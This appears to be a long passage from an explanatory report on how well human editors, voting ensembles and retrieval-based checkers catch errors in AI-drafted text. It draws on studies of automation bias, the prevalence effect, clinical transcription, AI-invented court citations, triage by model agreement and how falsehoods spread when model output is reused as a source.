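Experts miss errors too, especially small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a program's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Rating a video is partly subjective, so a two-point error can look like ordinary disagreement. The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the program's. They did so in 21% of 312 cases where the program was wrong and 17% of 960 cases where it was right, so their decision to revise depended little on whether the program was right.

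*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to calculate both rates. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer and sources given by a retrieval system called CORA, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong initial answers and changed 23 of their 521 right ones to wrong.

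So CORA helped the physicians. Whether the physicians improved on CORA is a separate matter, and it is the one that counts for editing. If CORA's answer is the draft and the physician's final answer is the edited version, the published counts imply the following:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |
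| Total | 644 | 92 |

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, a *c* of 33.7%, and ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, a *γ* of 10.4%. CORA alone was wrong 12.5% of the time, and the physicians using it were wrong 17.4% of the time. At these rates, they would have improved on a system only if it was wrong more than 23.6% of the time.

That probably understates what they could do as editors. They had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which may have made them reluctant to accept it, and models are better suited to exam questions than to patients. But the result is not unusual. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes two randomised trials in which doctors using a model did better than doctors without one on at least some tasks, but not necessarily better than the model alone. In Tao and colleagues'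 comparison, however, crowdworkers' revisions of models' answers did at least as much good as harm in nearly every combination of model and task.

### Automation bias

Some of these failures come from people's tendency to go along with a machine. Psychologists studied this tendency in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and military settings. The review distinguishes complacency, which is relying on automated advice, from automation bias, which is adopting the advice without checking it independently. It explains both by how people divide their attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling, so they skip checks most often when they are busy.

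The measured rate of automation bias depends on which cases are counted in the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with a program's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the program. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. The paper's rate of automation bias is about 7%, which is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 assessments. As a share of the 67 changed answers, they are about 57%.

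But an expert can make this mistake only when she is right and the program is wrong, which was probably not the case in most of the 560 assessments. Chanda and colleagues report that their physicians abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) in which they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Those 17 cases were only 2.3% of all the decisions, but the 35% is the relevant figure for predicting how a reviewer will respond to a false claim that she would have got right by herself.

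Time pressure did not make the pathology experts switch wrongly more often. When they were hurried, though, their estimates were further from the truth.

Citations can strengthen the effect. Chanda and colleagues' physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought that none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who were already persuaded by the wrong answer may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. Either way, the researchers had told the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer and repeated this above every rating, but the instruction did not protect them.

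Explanations don't reliably protect people from a program's errors either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Systematically biased advice from a program lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

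People can miss errors even when the subject isn't difficult. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes journalists, some of them professionals, who filmed videos from AI-written scripts without fixing phrases that the program had made up. Judging phrases is part of a journalist's job, so presumably they could have caught these errors but weren't looking for them.

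### Making people check

The obvious remedy is to require editors to consult a source. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, people who had to run their own searches did no better on false answers than people who were given the results, so the benefit seems to come from the information rather than the effort of finding it. The physicians who rated CORA's citations also looked at sources, but the answer may already have influenced how they read them.

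An editor can read the source first, write down what it says on the point, and only then look at the draft. RARR's comparison step is similar. This takes little effort to try, but it is not known whether it helps people as much as it helped RARR.

The number of claims a reviewer checks also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model checked short financial briefs on three companies, some of which contained one wrong figure, such as one from the wrong quarter or with two digits swapped. When it could look up only one line of the companies' accounts, it caught about a third of the errors, picking the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have (32% against 15%). With nine lookups it caught every error. The experiment isn't direct evidence about human editors, because a person would tire of checking, unlike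 the model, and many claims can't be settled by a single line in the accounts. But when a complete and reliable source exists, looking everything up can evidently make up for poor judgment about which claims to doubt.

Highlighting doubtful claims takes less work, but its usefulness depends on how accurately the program picks them out. With the checking model used by Mulakkayala and colleagues, an editor who looked up only the highlighted claims would miss 14% of the errors, and three in five of her lookups would find nothing wrong. She may also read the rest less carefully because she assumes the program has checked it. To find out, a team would have to measure how many errors she catches in the text that isn't highlighted.

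### Why people miss rare errors

In the invented example, the editor noticed a smaller share of the errors when there were fewer of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it among radiologists and airport baggage screeners. In experiments reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

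If nearly all the cells are healthy, a slightly odd-looking one is probably healthy too, so it makes sense to require stronger signs before calling it cancerous. The students knew the proportion in advance and seem to have adjusted to it, so this isn't simply laziness. But missing a cancer is usually far worse than raising a false alarm, and the same is often true of missing a falsehood.

Epping and colleagues found that the majority verdict of seven students on each picture was wrong about the rare cancerous cells more often than a single student's verdict. This follows from Condorcet's theorem, since each student was more likely to miss such a cell than to catch it. Two editors should therefore look up any claim that either of them doubts. If each independently notices 40% of the errors, this rule catches 64% of them, whereas requiring both to object would catch only 16%.

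The figure of 51.1% doesn't apply to editing, because the students had nothing to look up and recognising a cell is unlike reading a paragraph. But editors probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, so they would miss a growing share as models improve. In Wilde and colleagues' test of news questions, GPT-5.5's false claims were already much rarer than even the rarest cells the students had to recognise.

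Epping and colleagues tested ways to reduce missed cancerous cells on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In the images to be labelled, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The platform also mixes in images with known answers and gives workers feedback on their answers to these. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and statistically adjusting the probabilities reduced them further.

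Seeded errors are an editor's equivalent of the feedback images. Someone plants false claims in a draft and keeps a list of them, which also makes it possible to estimate how much the editor misses. Suppose a publisher plants 20 in the second draft, which has 20 false claims of its own, and the editor finds 8 of the planted ones and 8 of the others. She seems to notice about 40% of errors, so the publisher, who doesn't know how many false claims the draft already had, would estimate that it had about 20 and that 12 remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the 95% interval for her detection rate runs from 19% to 64%. Planting 100 would narrow it to roughly 30% to 50%.

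Planting that many errors would also raise the share of false claims from 2% to 11%, which might well make her more alert than she is in ordinary work. Her extra alertness would improve the draft, but her measured rate would then make her look better than she usually is. The same would happen if the planted errors were easier to spot than the ones models really make. Whoever plants the errors also has to make sure that all of them are removed before publication.

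### Court filings and a consultancy report

Lawyers are responsible for what they file in court, so they should catch any citation to a case that doesn't exist before it reaches a judge. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with material invented by AI, usually fake citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database contained about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By the end of May 2026 it contained 1,522. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, reports 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

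The database entry for *H. C. v. Contreras* lists both a judge and a lawyer as parties using AI, although it marks the use of AI as implied, not established. A California appeals court reversed the judgment in May 2026. Other cases in the database ended with a warning, a fine or a referral to the lawyers' professional body.

Review can fail in the same way outside the courts. In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave an Australian government department a report that cited academic papers that didn't exist and quoted an invented passage from a court judgment. Both the firm and the department could have checked the references, but a university researcher noticed the errors after publication. The firm agreed to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars.

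These cases prove that professional review can miss errors that a few minutes of searching would have exposed, but not how often this happens. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, or how many the courts also missed. The rise from 712 to 2,184 could come from wider use of AI, worse checking or more suspicious judges. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who had no professional to review their work. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society leaves these people out and covers the cases involving American lawyers, but by its own account its sample went out of date almost immediately.

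Academic publishing allows a better estimate because researchers can examine every citation in a large body of work instead of relying on complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracks the share of citations in four large collections that match no known publication. Some citations failed to match before language models existed, because of typing errors and gaps in the indexes, so the paper uses that earlier share as a baseline and attributes any excess to invented references. The excess estimates how many invented references passed every check by authors, reviewers and editors. It doesn't give a detection rate, which would also require knowing how many they caught.

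### Trained editors with a complete source

People do much better when they have training and a source that settles every question. Hospitals have long used speech recognition to turn doctors' dictation into notes, which professional transcriptionists then correct from the recording before the doctor reviews and signs them. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, compared 217 notes at each stage with their own careful transcripts of the recordings:

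| | Speech recognition | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with at least one of these | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced errors by 94%, and clinically significant errors, which could affect a patient's care, by 91%. Doctors then removed about half of the remaining significant errors. These figures are net of any errors the editors introduced, such as a few misspellings, so the true correction rate was slightly higher.

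Errors involving clinical information fell by 90%, compared with 95% for those in ordinary English. A garbled phrase is easy to notice, as when the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", but a wrong drug name may look normal. The software wrote "Verapamil", a heart medicine, where the doctor had said "Rapamune", which suppresses the immune system. In another note, the software dropped "as needed" from a prescription for oxycodone, a strong painkiller, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

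Even people whose only job was to find errors missed some. In a sample of 33 notes, two annotators marked 329 errors between them, but only 171 were marked by both. Most of those that only one annotator marked were minor. Zhou and colleagues' counts of remaining errors may therefore be somewhat low.

Editors of chatbot drafts rarely have such favourable conditions, because language models seldom produce obvious nonsense and most drafts have no recording to check against. The closest case is newer medical software that listens to a consultation and writes the note. *For the record*, a review of this software, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because a doctor has to notice that something is missing.

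Doctors correct facts in AI-drafted clinical notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* examined 200 consultations and found that edits to orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%) were much more common than edits to style (7.2%). But the study looked only at what the doctors changed, so it can't show what share of the errors they corrected.

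Translation has the same gap, although agencies have employed people to correct machine translations for decades. *LangMark* (2025) is a collection of 206,983 short English passages, mostly from marketing documents, each with a machine translation and a professional's edited version of it. The editors needed more than five years' experience and worked with the original text, glossaries and lists of terms to leave untranslated. Their employer regularly assessed their work and gave more training or other assignments to those whose work fell short.

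The editors were told to edit the translation, not rewrite it, and the German versions had almost exactly the same average length before and after. The changes were still substantial, with word edits equal to about 15% of the text's length for Italian and 31% for German. Many of the edits required an understanding of context. For example, the German translation of "pitch" used the word for tar where the text meant a sales pitch.

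An editor who has the English text can check the whole translation against it, as a transcriptionist can check a transcript against the recording. But she can't use the English text to check whether its claims are true, and a faithful translation of a false sentence is also false. Like most datasets for training and testing translation programs, *LangMark* treats the edited versions as correct, so it can be used to measure how much editors change but not how many errors they leave or add.

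### What editing costs in time

The main drawback of human correction is the time it takes. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. The software took about a minute to draft the note for a 15-minute consultation. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, which is worthwhile only if writing the notes from scratch would take longer.

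Correction also delays the finished text. In the hospitals Zhou and colleagues studied, the median time from the end of a dictation to the return of the corrected note was about an hour, and doctors took another 23 hours to sign it. Most of that time was presumably spent waiting.

Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages have found little or no time saved. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the most favourable figure, a saving of about 20 seconds per message in a study at NYU. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations,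 which concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. The analysis compared AI-written replies with real ones, so this conclusion seems to be inferred from how much the drafts would need changing, not from measured editing times.

Unused drafts also take time to read. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts offered to them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

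Doctors can save time by sending a draft unread, so a clinic that times them without counting the errors they leave could mistake automation bias for efficiency. Planting errors in drafts would show the difference, and this can be done in a simulation, where no patient receives the reply. If doctors answer 20 seconds faster with a draft and still catch the planted errors, the draft has made them more efficient.

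## Combining the methods in one pipeline

An editor's time is usually the most expensive part of correction, so programs should remove the errors they can before she starts reading. A travel publisher's pipeline might retrieve sources, have a model draft the text, revise the draft against a second search, have several models vote on each claim in the revised draft, and then give the result to an editor.

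### The order of the steps

Retrieval has to come before drafting, but the publisher can choose the order of the other steps. Checking claims against sources works better before a vote than after it, because the models can then vote on whether a passage supports a claim instead of relying on what they learned in training. The editor should come last, because a program that rewrote the text after her could undo her corrections, and nobody would check the result.

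Each step should pass on the material it used as well as its result. If the editor receives a claim marked "corrected" without the passage the correction was based on, she has to repeat the search or trust the program. She also needs the original wording, to see whether the program introduced the error, and any answers that lost the vote, since one of them may be right. A rewriting model needs the passage too, though the small models in Dutta and colleagues' experiment often followed a false correction even when they had the passage.

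### Two steps in numbers

Suppose the publisher's drafts contain 1,000 claims, 15% of them false. The publisher has tested its rewriting program and its editor separately, both on unedited drafts. The program corrected 50% of the false claims and spoiled 2% of the true ones, and the editor corrected 40% and spoiled 1%. The table applies the one-step rule twice, first with the editor's measured rate and then with a lower one:

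| | False before | Fixed | Newly false | False after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting against sources | 150 | 75 | 17 | 92 (9.2%) |
| Editor, if *c* is still 40% | 92 | 37 | 9 | 64 (6.4%) |
| Editor, if *c* is only 20% | 92 | 18 | 9 | 83 (8.3%) |

The lower rate is plausible because the program and the editor tend to find the same errors. Working alone, she would have fixed 60 of the 150 false claims. If 45 of those are among the 75 the program has already fixed, she can fix only 15 of the other 75, or 20%. Both can easily correct a wrong opening date, but both may fail to correct a false claim about a family-run hotel with no website.

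With this overlap, the editor removes a net 9 false claims instead of the predicted 28. Multiplying separately measured rates therefore overstates the gain when the steps miss the same false claims. It can also understate the gain if the editor is good at finding what the program misses. Based on the separate tests alone, she could fix anywhere from none to 80% of the remaining false claims, which would leave a final falsehood rate between 10.1% and 2.7%. Only testing her on the program's output can narrow that range.

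Reversing the two steps would matter much less. If each step's rates stayed the same, the falsehood rate would be 6.7% instead of 6.4%, because the program spoils more claims than the editor does and no later step would fix them.

### Reitich's test of successive steps

Reitich tested whether the rates of two steps can predict their combined effect. Mistral solved 600 math problems alone, then solved them again with Llama 3.2's worked solutions in its input. Qwen 2.5 then checked each answer and replaced any that it judged wrong. Reitich scored the answers after each of these three stages and repeated the experiment on two more samples of 600.

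There are two ways to estimate how often an answer that starts wrong ends up right. The direct estimate compares the first score with the last. The composed estimate uses the rates of the two steps:

*c*₁(1 − *γ*₂) + (1 − *c*₁)*c*₂

The first term covers answers that the first step corrects and the second leaves alone, and the other covers answers that only the second step corrects. The same method works for answers that start right. The two estimates agree if Qwen's treatment of an answer depends only on whether the answer is right when Qwen receives it. They could differ if Qwen were better at fixing errors that came from Llama's solutions than errors that Mistral made from the start.

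Within each sample, the estimates were close, with an average gap of 0.02 to 0.06 on a measure where zero is perfect agreement, although the largest single difference for any type of problem was 13 percentage points. When Reitich used the rates from two samples to predict the third, the gap grew to 0.10 to 0.17. It shrank to 0.02 to 0.03 when he weighted the initially right and initially wrong answers by their number, which suggests that much of the larger gap came from unreliable estimates for the smaller group.

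The type of problem mattered too. For one of the samples, Reitich used a single set of rates to predict the final accuracy on each type of problem. The predictions were 12 points too high for pairs of equations and 11 points too high for the most deeply nested arithmetic, but 4 to 7 points too low for everything else. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the prediction for the whole sample was less than a point off. Using separate rates for each type reduced the average error per type from 6.9 points to 2.7.

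Reitich also measured Qwen's rates on the previous step's answers. The publisher's calculation was wrong because it used an editing rate measured on unedited drafts. Reitich tested only one chain of small models on mathematics, so a publisher would have to repeat the comparison on its own pipeline.

### Choosing which claims to correct

A pipeline can introduce fewer errors by correcting only doubtful claims, since a correction step can make a correct claim wrong. A claim may be doubtful because the models disagree about it, the search found no evidence, or a model reports low confidence. Stated confidence is the weakest of these signals unless someone has checked it against known answers, since models are often overconfident.

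The program can rewrite a doubtful claim, withhold it or send it to a person. Rewriting makes sense if there is a passage to rewrite from. Without one, the model would have to guess, so it is better to withhold the claim or have someone investigate.

Suppose three models vote on the publisher's 1,000 claims after the rewriting step, when 92 are false:

| | Claims | False | Lookups per error fixed |
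|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, all models approve | 800 | 32 (4%) | 31 |
| Evidence found, models disagree | 150 | 40 (27%) | 5 |
| No evidence found | 50 | 20 (40%) | 3 |

The last column assumes that the editor now looks up each claim she receives, which takes her two minutes, and that she fixes 80% of the false ones. She also spoils 1% of the true ones. The publisher has several options:

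| | Falsehood rate | Claims published | Editor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything unedited | 9.2% | 100% | None |
| Withhold all doubtful claims | 4.0% | 80% | None |
| Look up all doubtful claims | 4.5% | 100% | 6.7 hours |
| Look up disputed claims, withhold those without evidence | 4.3% | 95% | 5 hours |
| Look up every claim | 2.7% | 100% | 33 hours |

Withholding the doubtful claims takes little effort and gives a low falsehood rate, but it removes 140 true claims along with 60 false ones. For a travel guide, looking up the doubtful claims is probably worth a day of the editor's time. Looking up the other 800 would take more than three further days and remove about 18 more errors.

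An editor with limited time should start with the claims most likely to be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which uses models to help people correct two datasets, puts items with unreadable model output first in the queue. Items that the judging model approved go last and are reviewed only if there is time.

### Errors on which all the models agree

If the editor looks up only the doubtful claims, the 32 false claims that every model approved end up in the guide. They make up about 70% of the remaining errors. A stricter vote would not catch them, because the vote was already unanimous.

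Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, explain when unanimity is misleading. They set a quorum for repeated answers from a single model, and call a question deceptive if it draws the model towards one particular wrong answer. Its deceptiveness *δ* is that answer's share of all the replies that give either it or the right answer. From their definitions, the chance that a unanimous answer from *n* independent replies is right is

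(1 − *δ*)ⁿ / ((1 − *δ*)ⁿ + *δ*ⁿ)

With five replies and a *δ* of 0.2, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. With a *δ* of 0.6, it is wrong 88% of the time, and adding more replies raises that percentage.

Most of the questions in their medical test were evidently not very deceptive. A small Llama model extracted three facts from 500 reports on heart patients. As the researchers required more agreement, the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity, from 85% to 94% for the narrowing of a valve, and from 70% to 93% for leakage through it, but more questions went unanswered. *Beyond human gold standards* found the same trade-off when several small models extracted facts from abstracts of medical trials. It also suggests that reviewers recheck their own answers wherever at least four models contradict them.

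In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), several models decided which papers belonged in a review. They agreed much more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so there was little to gain from combining their decisions. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) concludes that disagreement between models can be used to select cases for review, but that agreement is not enough to settle a case.

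To estimate how many false claims all the models approved, someone has to check a random sample of the approved claims. If the publisher checked 100 of the 800 and found 4 false, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 1.6% to 9.8%. With 16 false out of 400, it would be about 2.5% to 6.4%.

### Triage before human review

Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, measured how well agreement works for deciding what people should review. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, extracted 22 facts from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. The researchers compared the most common answer with one that experts had agreed on, both word for word and by meaning:

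| Agreement | Items | Right, exact match | Right, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three of four | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two agree, the others each differ | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

The other 433 items had no single most common answer. Accepting the 910 unanimous answers without review would let through 43 that were wrong in meaning. Unanimous answers were also much less reliable on harder questions. By exact match, 96.6% were right for simple facts and 73.2% for moderately difficult questions. For the most difficult questions, which often concerned a study's methods, only 8 of 21 were right.

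Sanlier and colleagues estimate that reviewers would save 59% of their effort if they accepted unanimous answers, quickly checked those on which three models agreed, and fully reviewed the rest. This assumes a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review, but if it took half as long, the saving would still be 54%. The estimate depends more on how often the models agree. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (2025), the share of items sent to people because models disagreed or had low confidence ranged from none to 67%, depending on the task.

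Triage saves reviewers little work when missing an error is dangerous and the signals are weak. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested single models, models with retrieval, and various combinations for flagging urgent medical problems in 2,000 text messages from patients. One workflow used disagreement to decide which messages clinicians should read. It caught 93.9% of the hazards, but clinicians had to read 878 of every 1,000 messages. The signals were useful, since the workflow missed 5 hazards per 1,000 messages and choosing 878 at random would have missed about 10. But they saved clinicians only 12% of the reading. No combination was accurate enough to work without clinicians.

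### Voting over retrieved evidence

Other studies combine voting with retrieval and leave people out. Xie and Sun (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting*, had three copies of a small Llama model each write a search query. All three copies then answered from the same pool of documents, and the majority answer won. The table compares this with a single search and a single answer:

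| Exact answers | One search, one answer | Three searches and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| PopQA | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8% | 28.6% |

Questions in the first three benchmarks mostly need one fact each, and with 500 questions per benchmark, the differences are too small to mean much. Questions in the last two need facts from several documents. Most of the gain on those two probably came from the extra searches, since copies of one model that read the same documents tend to make the same mistakes.

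In *RAL2M* (2026), models voted on whether a retrieved reply fitted a user's question. Majority and weighted voting raised accuracy by 5–7% but lowered the hallucination rate only slightly.

*Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents M2C+, a program that bases each vote on separate evidence. It hides possibly wrong phrases in a claim, and a model fills the gaps using passages from one search method. The program prefers versions that the passages support and that stay close to the original claim. It does this with four search methods, then takes a vote among the four corrected claims.

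The researchers scored the results with SARI, which compares the words a program adds, keeps and deletes with those in a reference correction. On general claims from the FEVER dataset, the vote scored 50.7 out of 100 with the model Qwen 2.5, and the best single search method scored 50.4. On 100 scientific claims, the vote scored 38.5, lower than the best single method's 41.7, apparently because the weaker searches outvoted the best one. That was still slightly above the four methods' average of 38.1, so voting offers some protection to a team that doesn't know which search to trust.

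The small gain on FEVER is doubtful because the vote's separate scores for true and false claims average 51.8, not the reported 50.7, and this discrepancy is larger than the gain. The vote also took 37.5 hours to process the dataset, compared with 10.2 for a single search method.

Voting can discard a correct answer. In one case, a claim gave the number of Mormon members as 417. One of the candidate corrections had the right figure, 15,882,417, but 64,123 won the vote. An editor who saw all the candidates could have looked up the number.

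SARI scores can't be converted into a correction or corruption rate. They were much lower on true claims than on false ones, partly because harmless changes lower the score, such as replacing "an American" with the film director's name. Someone would have to check the edited versions of the true claims to learn how many the program made false.

### Keeping the pipeline useful

The publisher can keep track of whether each step still helps with a short routine:

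1. Save every claim before and after each step, together with the passages and votes.
2. Check a random sample regularly, including claims that all the models approved. A claim that no step changed needs checking only once.
3. Calculate *c* and *γ* for each step on the text it actually receives, separately for each main type of claim if there are enough.
4. Measure the rates again whenever the model, the sources, the instructions or the mix of subjects changes.
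5. Remove a step if the falsehood rate of the text reaching it is below its break-even point, then measure the remaining steps again.

Reitich tested a similar rule on new problems, using rates from two samples to predict that Mistral's worked solutions would make Llama 3.2 less accurate at every depth of arithmetic in a third sample. Leaving the solutions out kept average accuracy at 84.9%, compared with 64.9% when they were included.

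Removing one step can make another useful again. Suppose the publisher switches to a model that makes only 3% of its claims false, while the correction and corruption rates stay the same. The rewriting program now raises the falsehood rate to 3.4%, and the editor, who corrects only 20% of the false claims the program leaves, raises it to 3.7%. Without the program, the editor would again see the easy errors that it used to fix. If she still corrected 40% of the false claims, she would bring the rate down to 2.8%. She would have to correct at least 32% to lower the rate at all. People notice fewer errors when errors are rare, so the publisher should test her correction rate before relying on it.

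## When corrected text is reused as a source or for training

The program that checked the travel guide's draft could not determine whether a schoolteacher from Lyon was the first member of the public to climb the Eiffel Tower. If the publisher keeps the claim and puts the guide online, the next program to check the claim may find the guide and return "supported", even though there is no new evidence. If a developer then trains a model on the guide, that model may state the claim without searching.

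The same thing can happen inside an organisation. If a help desk saves its edited answers in the collection that its model searches, the model will later retrieve the errors that the editor missed and repeat them in new answers. The editor still sees each answer only once, so this differs from the steady state of a single text that she corrects repeatedly.

### A simple model of the pool

An invented model gives an idea of how much reuse can matter. Suppose that new documents replace the whole pool in each round. People write some of them, and models write the rest after reading the previous pool. The pool's next falsehood rate is

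*x*′ = (1 − *s*)*h* + *s*(1 − *k*)(*e* + *r* · *x*)

where

- *x* is the pool's current falsehood rate
- *s* is the share of the text that models write
- *h* is the falsehood rate of human text
- *e* is the rate of errors that models add themselves
- *r* is the share of the pool's falsehood that models pass on
- *k* is the share of the errors in model text that correction removes before publication.

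At the steady state, *x*′ equals *x*, which gives

*x*\* = ((1 − *s*)*h* + *s*(1 − *k*)*e*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *k*)*r*)

With *h* = 0.03, *s* = 0.6, *e* = 0.08 and *r* = 0.7, the falsehood rate without correction settles at 0.060/0.58, or 10.3%. If correction removes half of the errors in model text (*k* = 0.5), the rate settles at 0.036/0.79, or 4.6%. This is a drop of more than half, even though nobody corrects the human text, because later models can't copy errors that never entered the pool. If models copied nothing from the pool, the same correction would only lower the rate from 6.0% to 3.6%.

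Correction makes a bigger difference when models write more of the pool:

| Share written by models | No correction | Half the errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 10.3% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 20.3% | 5.7% |

Correction would have to remove about 70% of the models' errors to keep the pool as accurate as human text, whatever share of the text the models write.

The formula leaves out corruption, where the correction step makes true claims false. If this happened to 2% of the true claims in model text, the steady-state error rate would rise from 4.6% to 5.9%. The formula also assumes that copied errors are as easy to correct as new ones. This is probably too optimistic, because a checker that searches the pool can find support for a copied error. If correction removed half of the new errors and none of the copied ones, the rate would settle at 6.2%.

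Real pools keep old documents, and people copy from models too. Search programs don't choose documents at random. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) cites an experiment called Spiral of Silence, in which researchers repeatedly added generated answers to a search collection and found that the answers could push human-written material down the rankings. That would make *r* and *s* higher for what a model reads than for the pool as a whole.

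### Repeating a falsehood without endorsing it

Liu tested what happens to specific falsehoods when models read articles written by earlier models. The test paired each of twelve facts with a false version. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in September 2015, and the false version moved it to Houston. Four models (Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1) wrote short articles for a general audience from sets of twelve items. In each set, six items gave the false version and two gave the true one.

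After two rounds, Liu split each model's run into two branches. In one branch, two of the twelve input items were the articles from that branch's previous round. In the other, outside material replaced these articles, and three-quarters of it was false. The rest of the input was the same in both branches. The runs ended after five rounds and produced 768 articles in total.

Liu recorded separately whether an article contained the complete false claim, endorsed it or rejected it. An article that reports "some accounts place the briefing in Houston" contains the claim without endorsing or rejecting it. One that calls those accounts wrong contains the claim and rejects it. The table shows the results for the last round, with 96 articles in each branch:

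| | Outside material | Earlier articles | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (−4.2 to 11.5) |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.3 (−22.9 to 6.3) |
| Rejects it | 15 | 18 | +3.1 (−3.1 to 10.4) |
| Adopts the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.1 (−9.4 to 3.1) |

Only the increase in articles containing the false claim is clearly larger than chance would explain. Six of the seven additional articles came from Kimi, so the result may not hold for models in general. The rates were very high in both branches because the writers received far more false accounts than true ones. GLM provided the main labels and was also one of the four writers, though Qwen's labels showed a similar increase, from 79 to 84.

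The distinction between containing a claim and endorsing it still matters when deciding what to add to a collection. A checker who counted only endorsed falsehoods would have seen an improvement in Liu's experiment. She might also mark "some accounts place the briefing in Houston" as true, because some accounts do, but the next writer to use the text would still be given the wrong city. It is safer to remove the false version or state clearly that it is wrong.

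Liu also tried removing the false detail from the earlier articles while leaving the other items unchanged. In one article, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". The edits made almost no difference. Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the detail was left in, and 36 of 48 did when it was removed. In a repeat, the count was 36 in both cases. GLM still wrote that most posts placed the briefing in Houston, since other items in its input did. The test was fairly weak because more than half of the earlier articles had no acceptable edit and were left unchanged. But it suggests that a publisher who corrects one page gains little while copies of the error remain in the same search results.

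### Who keeps finding out what is true

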